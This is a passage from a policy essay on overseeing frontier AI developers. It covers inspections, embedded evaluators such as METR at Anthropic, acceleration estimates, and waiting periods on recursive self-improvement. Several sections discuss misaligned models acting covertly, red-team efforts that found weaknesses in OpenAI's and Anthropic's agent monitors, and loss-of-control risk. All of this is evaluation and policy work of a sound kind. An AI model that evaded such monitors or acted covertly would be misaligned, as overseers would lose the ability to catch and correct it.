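A court today would probably not add AI development to that list, since the first laws aimed at frontier developers are barely a year old. In *Patel*, the Court reasoned that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. The government would have a good argument that AI development is different when a company warns that its own products could cause a catastrophe. Even if that argument succeeded, the inspection rules would have to be clear and known to the companies.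 The White House's unpublished framework for vetting models does not have to satisfy *Burger* because it is voluntary, but a court might strike down a compulsory inspection programme whose rules were also unpublished.

Congress could avoid most of the constitutional difficulty by authorising scheduled inspections under administrative warrants, or written demands for logs that a company may challenge before handing them over. A company could also agree to inspection in a contract. Surprise visits and permanent offices are harder to impose, because a warrant normally covers a particular search, not an indefinite stay. The Constitution therefore restricts these more intrusive forms of oversight much more than it restricts sampling and milestone checks.

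### Secrets, leaks and political pressure

The law already gives trade secrets considerable protection. A federal employee who reveals one without authority commits a crime. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as a form of property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises confidentiality and then discloses them. ARI proposes exempting developers' filings on research automation from freedom of information requests and storing them under security that matches their sensitivity.

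These protections work better for documents than for ideas. An inspector who learns at one company that a training method works can't forget it before visiting the next, and the insight may fit in a sentence. Inspectors might also want jobs at the companies they examine. ARI would restrict such moves and rotate its teams. This reduces the temptation to be lenient, but with rotation, inspectors leave just as they come to understand a company's systems. A better protection is to show inspectors less, because those who mainly read logs of risky tasks and records of permissions would learn much less about a company's research strategy than those who read every experiment plan.

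Political misuse is harder to prevent, because the people who control the agency may be misusing it. An official who knew that a company's next model was in trouble could favour a competitor or threaten the company with exposure. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June would give a company reason to take such a threat seriously.

There are also signs of pressure on CAISI, the obvious home for an inspectorate. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Earlier in the year, according to Tom's Hardware, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was ousted after four days as its head. Both cases suggest that CAISI could not easily resist an improper request for a company's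 secrets, though neither shows that anyone misused them.

This creates a problem for Fist and colleagues' recommendation that CAISI have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet. They consider CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. A direct line could save time in an emergency, but it could also expose inspectors to political instructions and reveal a company's secrets to people who don't need to know them. Congress could allow urgent warnings to go to the White House but deny it access to the underlying records, and require a log of every official who opens them.

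Making the agency formally independent might help, though less than it once seemed to. The NRC's commissioners serve fixed five-year terms, but President Trump dismissed one in 2025. Keeping the most sensitive material on the companies' premises is a more dependable protection, because the agency would then have no records of it for a politician to misuse.

### Two proposals for government examiners

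ARI's plan is more ambitious. It would cover any developer that has started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Because the plan counts spending rather than revenue, it would include a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. Federal evaluators would test the models, and a dedicated team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine the company's safety practices. ARI wants both because testing can reveal that a model has crossed a threshold and the company has done nothing about it, while an examination can reveal that the company never ran the test.

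ARI calls these examinations "continuous", but its plan relies mainly on scheduled reviews at critical points in development and deployment. An incident report or a whistleblower could also prompt an examination. The plan is therefore much less intrusive than having an official watch every experiment.

The examiners would check whether a company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework meets federal standards. Ball's doubts about officials' ability to write good standards apply mainly to the second check. An inspector can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without knowing what the ideal tests would be. It would make sense for the agency to begin by checking whether companies follow their frameworks, and to start judging whether the frameworks are adequate as it learns more.

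Fist and colleagues propose a lighter approach, in which CAISI would place some of its staff in frontier companies to learn about their major research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk. If companies agreed, this would raise few constitutional problems and could start soon. But the plan gives these staff no stated power to demand documents or order corrections, and a company that disliked their questions might withdraw its consent. CAISI could also pay companies for safety work, for example by subsidising computing power for alignment teams. It could then be a company's customer, adviser and observer at once, which might make its staff reluctant to report bad news. Placed staff would help keep the government informed, but they would not replace inspectors.

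### Pay, expertise and the $84 million budget

Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and cite an earlier recommendation of 184 staff. The Institute for Progress reached the budget figure by assuming a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplying it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. That gives about $351,000 per person, or $64.7 million for 184 people. Adding 10% for overhead brings the total to $71.1 million, and adding 18% of that sum for contractors and computing power brings it to $83.9 million.

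The estimate covers the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI: bringing experts into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring the field, and sharing the results with industry and other countries. It does not include inspecting companies. The 60 reviewers in the earlier example would add about a third to the proposed staff and, on the same assumptions, roughly $27 million a year to the $84 million. Reading every log at all five companies would cost about $2.7 billion.

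So cost is a convincing objection to total surveillance but a weak one to sampling. Still, $27 million for sampling is a lot for CAISI, which has an operating budget of about $15 million. The president's request for the 2027 financial year would raise that budget to $27 million, and sampling alone could use up all of it. The Institute for Progress calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on this work if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does, so low political priority is more of an obstacle than affordability.

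Even with enough money, CAISI might not be able to hire the right people. Leading AI companies can pay experienced researchers several times the federal salary, and the institute acknowledges that CAISI would have to exceed the normal pay cap for senior staff. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers. Recruiting would still be difficult if candidates thought they might lose their jobs as quickly as Burns did.

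ARI believes the constraint is "one of volume, not competence", because the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably can't continuously examine every developer in every area of risk. Its plan has five such areas, so five developers would mean 25 examinations in each round. It says accredited private evaluators could eventually take on some of this work. In Hyperdimensional, Ball is more pessimistic about competence, because governments struggle to recruit experts and to buy and use technology. CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models show that it can test a finished system, but auditing a research programme requires different skills, and CAISI has no public record of doing that. A trial at one or two willing companies would provide better evidence than either side has now.

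### Whether the companies' own access is enough

Companies can see far more than any outside inspector could, but they don't always notice problems in time. Fist and colleagues cite a Reuters report in which sources said that OpenAI had failed to notice the Hugging Face attack for a week. An employee who finds a problem may also have to persuade managers to delay a valuable project. An outside inspector would have no commercial stake in that project.

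Ball compares safety checks with financial auditing, in which private firms check companies' accounts and government regulators do not go through every company's books. This arrangement covers most companies, but the largest banks also have government examiners, because a mistake there could harm people who never dealt with the bank. Frontier developers are few and their failures could also harm outsiders, so in these respects they resemble large banks more than ordinary listed companies.

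Some developers now accept some government oversight. OpenAI writes that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Amodei wants legislation to include testing, auditing and outside evaluators inside companies. Large developers may like rules that also bind their competitors, and they can afford compliance more easily than newcomers can. Still, their support makes it hard to argue that any outside access to early research would be intolerable.

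Congress could act before a team of inspectors has been trained, by requiring large developers to log every task that changes training code, safety tests or monitoring. Neither AI agents nor staff should be able to alter these logs. The companies would bear most of the cost, and no official would need to enter a laboratory at that stage. Once inspectors arrived, they could use the logs to review work done in the months before they were hired.

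## Evaluators and auditors working inside companies

Private evaluators can start work inside a company before Congress has agreed on government inspectors or hired any. Embedded evaluators have nearly the same access as employees but belong to a separate organisation that publishes its own conclusions. No government official sees the research, and the public no longer has to rely entirely on the company's word. But the company usually chooses its evaluators and can dismiss them.

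Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. It also argues that testers who see only the model can't assess a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and that much of the risk lies in these procedures. Apollo has a stake in the argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. But its point about timing is hard to dispute, since the break-in happened during an internal test.

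### Anthropic's terms

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six people, according to a Ukrainian report on the terms (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

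Anthropic selects the evaluators itself. It looks for expertise in testing frontier models, including knowledge of how such tests go wrong, and for independence, which rules out its shareholders. It is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

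METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. If the two disagree about a redaction, METR may say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Readers can then learn that METR objects, but they can't judge the dispute for themselves.

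To protect companies' secrets, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a code name. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also a target for thieves. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

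The October terms are more generous than METR's earlier terms. For example, when METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The table compares that agreement with the October terms and with METR's two larger autumn studies.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
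|---|---|---|
| Summary on Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit the text, subject to METR's approval |
| Review of the misalignment claim, October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |
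| Terms announced on October 15 | Internal tools, offices and staff | No veto, and redactions only in set categories |

The November assessment came out three weeks after the announcement, but Anthropic still had the broader right to redact, so the assessment doesn't show how well the narrower categories will work.

### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of automated research inside a company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but it gave METR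 more than METR had expected (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The team did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one.

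Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

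METR got only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could exaggerate the later increase.

METR learned when most Anthropic employees gained access to each model, so it could place models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. These extra points made a lasting change in the speed of progress look more likely than a single jump. Epoch AI, which had found steady progress since September 2024, did not have this information. Access to a company's internal records can therefore change the answer to a question that outsiders have already studied carefully.

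It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher said that AI let people try many ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to code, while another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. METR was right to treat the polls as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run.

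The 80% matters because Anthropic's threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as in the past and twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Suppose that progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has made progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. This would meet the first requirement but not the second. Small changes in either guess could reverse this. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same report and thought the threshold had probably been crossed already (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

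### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

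Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The concern is serious, because a report meant to warn about acceleration could contribute to it. But almost any good evidence about how a company speeds up its research might help a competitor, so the same reason could justify removing most of an evaluator's findings on the subject. METR recorded the explanation without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

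METR could still reveal a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence, though not false, made Anthropic sound safely below a threshold that it thought it might already have passed.

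### Anthropic's claim that misalignment risk was low

The same August report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their study was much smaller than the November one. They relied only on the internal version of the report and did not have the access that Anthropic announced that month.

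Anthropic argued that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that its training and tests make hidden, severe misalignment unlikely, and that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the alignment training and the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that appeared only in the private version of the report made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

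This partial agreement is less reassuring than the rating itself. If the risk is low because models can't yet do much covertly, it may rise with the next model even if Anthropic's training and monitoring don't get worse. A company whose research is speeding up will also have less time to improve both.

METR had reached a similar verdict on the February report's section on automated research, agreeing that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence, but it was persuaded by its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. In both cases, METR's agreement was less useful than its finding that Anthropic had not shown enough to justify its conclusion.

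### OpenAI and the limits of talking to evaluators

Other companies have admitted outsiders for shorter and narrower work. Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with Anthropic, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of misalignment in agents used internally. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found a number of new weaknesses. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks doing the same at Anthropic and had also found weaknesses.

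OpenAI's relations with METR became part of a public dispute that month. On October 9, the company announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

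The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

It is unclear from the public record who is right. A company can reasonably limit what its staff tell even an approved evaluator, and an employee could break those limits with good intentions. Either way, the dispute affects evaluators. Much of METR's evidence at Anthropic came from people who explained what the internal figures meant. If employees think a careless answer could get them fired, they will say less, and even an evaluator with full access may not find out which records to open.

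SB 53's whistleblower rules don't protect these employees when they warn a private evaluator. Legislators could extend the rules to cover warnings to evaluators whom a company has formally admitted. Companies could also agree in writing, before an evaluator arrives, which subjects staff may discuss and who will settle disputes about answers already given.

### Who pays, and who sets the standards

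METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, but they do give it free tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for use of their models. At Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data. In August it reported that donors had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, though it does need permission to work inside the company.

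*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks ties this close would disqualify a financial auditor. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Finally, METR had only about 35 employees, and Anthropic could remove them at any time.

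The social ties are a good reason not to treat METR as the equivalent of a bank examiner. They haven't stopped it from criticising Anthropic in public, although readers can't know whether an evaluator without those ties would have been harsher. The November result also doesn't look like an attempt to confirm existing beliefs, since Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The concern about staffing is stronger, because sending six people to each of five developers would take 30 of METR's 35 employees. Its new funding could pay for more staff, but METR would have to hire them from the same small pool of experts as the companies.

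The problem of payment is more direct with Accenture, because Anthropic will pay the firm to evaluate it, though Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people who run its evaluation business might find it harder to risk losing Anthropic.

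Evidence from pollution auditing supports pooled funding. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and emissions are much easier to measure than a model's intentions. Even so, it suggests that AI developers should pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators.

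Someone would also have to decide who is qualified to assess companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the White House Accord calls for outside assessments but doesn't define who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai would have assessors disclose their commercial ties before they start, work to defined criteria and submit to independent checks of their quality. A firm that helped design a company's safeguards should be careful about judging them. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from such rules, but Anthropic acknowledges the same gap, saying that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

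Standards for evaluators are possible without agreement on how to measure misalignment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* already divides the subject into three questions that evaluators could ask at every company: whether its internal incidents point to worse misalignment that training has hidden, whether its agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is accelerating its research. If evaluators at different companies answered these questions, readers could at least compare their reports.

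### Influence without authority

The November assessment took a little over 27 person-weeks of full-time work. METR obtained a usable estimate of the speed of Anthropic's research, found that the company's private view was less reassuring than its public one, and caused no reported delays to experiments. This is good evidence that outsiders can study early research without intolerable intrusion, but weaker evidence that they can police it. Anthropic had invited METR in, and METR measured speed from records the company chose to share, which is a different task from searching millions of lines of agents' logs for sabotage.

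METR can't stop a training run, order a correction or keep working inside Anthropic without the company's permission. Its influence comes from reporting faults that a company wants to fix, such as the weaknesses in the monitoring systems, and from publicizing those it might prefer to leave unfixed. After METR criticized the February report, Anthropic prepared changes to the public version. Five days after the November reports, Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold. It did not attribute that decision to METR, but it would have been awkward to keep telling investors that the threshold was some way off.

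Publicity works less well when the company has redacted the evidence, because critics can't press it about findings they haven't seen. It would also fail against a company that refused to admit any evaluators. A law could address both problems without giving evaluators the power to halt research. It could require every large developer to host a qualified team and to explain to a regulator any decision to end a team's access. It could also let evaluators send their full findings to that regulator in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the complete November report. A routine right to share such reports with the regulator would be quicker, and officials could read Anthropic's analysis of bottlenecks without OpenAI or Google learning how to remove them.

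## Approvals, waiting periods and bans on self-improvement

METR's evaluators could report that Anthropic's research was speeding up, but they had no power to slow it down. A law could restrain development itself by requiring approval before a company trains a model or uses it internally, or by imposing a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one. It could also make companies move resources out of AI research once they cross a threshold, or ban self-improvement. Any such law would have to define the work it restrains, and there is no agreement on that definition even among people who agree about the danger.

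### Whether a coding agent counts

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to improve the code that filters training data, and the next model turns out slightly better as a result. This is recursive self-improvement (RSI) under the definition in Amodei's November essay, but not under the one Anthropic published in June 2026, because the agent did not design and develop its successor on its own. Amodei's definition, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), covers any use of AI models to improve the next generation, with data filtering as a mundane example. He reserves "full RSI" for cases where models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

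Companies could continue everything they do today under a ban that used the June definition, but one based on the November definition would outlaw work they have done for years.

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson tries to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Lorica distinguishes a bounded improvement from a change to the process that produces further improvements, but he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear, enforceable definition. His distinction is hard to apply to the coding agent, because a better filter is a bounded improvement but also part of the process that will produce the next coding agent. Jackson's question about configurations seems more useful to a regulator, because a company's records can show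 whether an agent may change training code without review, but not whether an improvement was bounded.

Another approach is to limit how fast AI improves, whatever the method. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes "weak" recursion, in which AI-assisted research moves faster than institutions can respond, from "strong" recursion, which could end in an intelligence explosion. Leicht argues that an enforced speed limit on progress would in effect ban strong recursion. The regulator would not need to define self-improvement, but it would need a reliable measure of progress, which nobody has yet. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and a company accused of breaking a limit within that range could easily dispute the charge.

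### Approval before training or internal use

Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploy it internally. The government could block training, internal deployment or commercial release if that step posed an unacceptable risk to the public. According to the text Lifland quotes, officials would have to follow a well-defined process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

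Development would therefore continue unless the government objected. A bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, would instead require companies to get a license from a new federal agency before both training and deployment, according to a summary described in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026).

Approval before training comes early enough to prevent a dangerous model from existing, but officials have no model to test and can judge only the company's plans, such as how it will protect the weights and isolate the model. Approval before internal use lets officials test the model, but by then it may already have acted during training, and someone could steal it. A law could require both approvals, with different criteria for each.

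The harder problem is deciding which safety arguments are good enough for approval. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In Westover's view, officials under pressure to let development continue would therefore accept weak arguments, and companies would carry on as before with official approval. Westover also thinks that approval tied to dangerous deployments may come too late, because thieves could steal a company's new algorithms even if it never built a dangerous model.

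METR's October review of Anthropic supports the first point. METR agreed that the risk was low but not that the company had shown it. A regulator that required confidence would have had to refuse approval, while one that accepted a best guess would have granted it. Still, Lifland, who works with Westover at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a long slowdown, supports giving the government the power to block. He expects the judgements to be contested but thinks this is better than leaving companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Lorica, who is on the sceptical side, also doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough, though he thinks it is practical, at least in principle, to require an evaluation before an internal model helps to develop its successor.

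Approval also takes time. METR's November study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. If a regulator needed that long to examine each model before internal use, the delay would be about as long as the waiting period that Amodei proposes.

### A waiting period in law and Anthropic's own version

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. To slow them down, his November essay proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

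Anthropic has adopted a shorter period for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Parekh's *AI* (2026) notes that Amodei describes this and Anthropic's other recent steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period.

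With a waiting period, nobody has to decide whether using a coding agent counts as self-improvement. During the wait, a new model can't edit the data filter or run experiments for its successor, but an older model can do both. The company only has to know which model is doing the work, when that model finished training and whether the work is meant to make later models more capable. The rule limits speed but not autonomy, because once the period ends, a model can lawfully build its whole successor without human help unless another rule or an extension prevents it.

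Parekh explains that Anthropic's wait doesn't apply to safety and security work. From the first day, the company can use the new model for tasks such as looking for security holes in its own systems or studying misalignment. This is probably the best feature of the plan, because it gives safety teams a two-week head start with the strongest model. But safety work overlaps with work that improves models. An agent that checks training code for sabotage will also find ordinary bugs, and fixing them may improve the next model. A company could reasonably let the agent report such bugs during the wait but postpone the repairs, unless a bug created a safety problem.

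Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei says the delay wasn't caused by an incident or a credible concern about one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

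Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times reports that it also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until the filters that detect misuse improve. The pause on releases does not slow research, because staff can still use the unreleased models.

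### How much a wait slows research

If all capability research stopped during the wait, the effect would depend on how long a company takes to produce each new model. This table adds the wait to that time, assuming the two don't overlap.

| Model cycle without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days (12% longer) | 180 days (50% longer) | 210 days (75% longer) |
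| 30 days | 44 days (47% longer) | 90 days (200% longer) | 120 days (300% longer) |

A fixed wait matters most when development is fastest. With a 90-day wait, a company that could build a model in 30 days would produce about three a year instead of twelve. Even if AI could build a successor in a day, each generation would take 91 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote Amodei's comparison with a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. The comparison suits the 90-day wait better than the 14-day one, which would allow about 24 generations a year if each took a day to build.

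In practice the two periods overlap, because research continues with the previous model. If a new model would make research 1.25 times as fast, the old one can do in 90 days what the new one would do in 90 ÷ 1.25, or 72 days. The wait therefore delays progress by 18 days instead of 90. A 14-day wait delays it by less than three. In general, a wait of *W* days delays progress by *W*(1 − 1/*r*) days, where *r* is how many times as fast research would be with the new model. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the 90-day wait would delay progress by 45 days. The rule therefore causes little delay when the two models are similar, and more when the new one is a big leap.

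OpenAI's restriction of Astra in August had a similar result, because other models soon took up most of the computing power it freed.

These losses accumulate over several generations, so forecasters have tried to estimate the total. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might automate its own development, and Gould and Bostock ran their own calculation with the same model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a different measure, a 15% cap on the share of a company's computing power used for capability research.

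| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
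| 15% cap on research computing from January 2027 | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

These figures are all estimates, and Lifland calls his own highly uncertain. The first two sets come from the same model, so neither is independent evidence for the other. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which he considers generous. But the delays are short because research continues with a slightly older model, and that holds whatever the exact numbers are.

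Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would add about four months. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, supposes that six more generations would lead to a loss of control, so 14-day waits would postpone it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He deliberately assumes that no research happens during the waits, which makes his estimate more than twice Gould and Bostock's.

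The six-week training delay has the least effect on speed, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. It is better to judge the delay by Anthropic's stated purpose, which is to improve security before training, while there are no weights to steal.

### Slowing down once a company crosses a threshold

The employees' letter of July 2026 asked for the tools to slow automated AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. Fist and colleagues point out that such a request could lead to many policies, and propose a conditional one.

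The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded one, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer, and helping society withstand AI's effects. AI might still improve much faster than it does today, as long as it didn't make a leap like Anthropic's Mythos every day.

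This version imposes little burden if automation stalls, because the "then" part never takes effect. People with different forecasts can also agree on it in advance. But Fist and colleagues leave the thresholds to later analysis. Anthropic has already declared that it meets its own threshold for automated research, so a government that copied that definition would have to act now. A government that waited for full automation might act too late.

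Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer more specific rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. One version would require a company to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training. As a long-term aim, they suggest that outside assessors could enforce a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month for each company. A company that stayed just below that ceiling for a year would create a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12), and five such companies would create a combined risk of about 45% if the risks were independent. A ceiling meant to protect the public would have to be far lower, and no assessor can yet measure risks that small.

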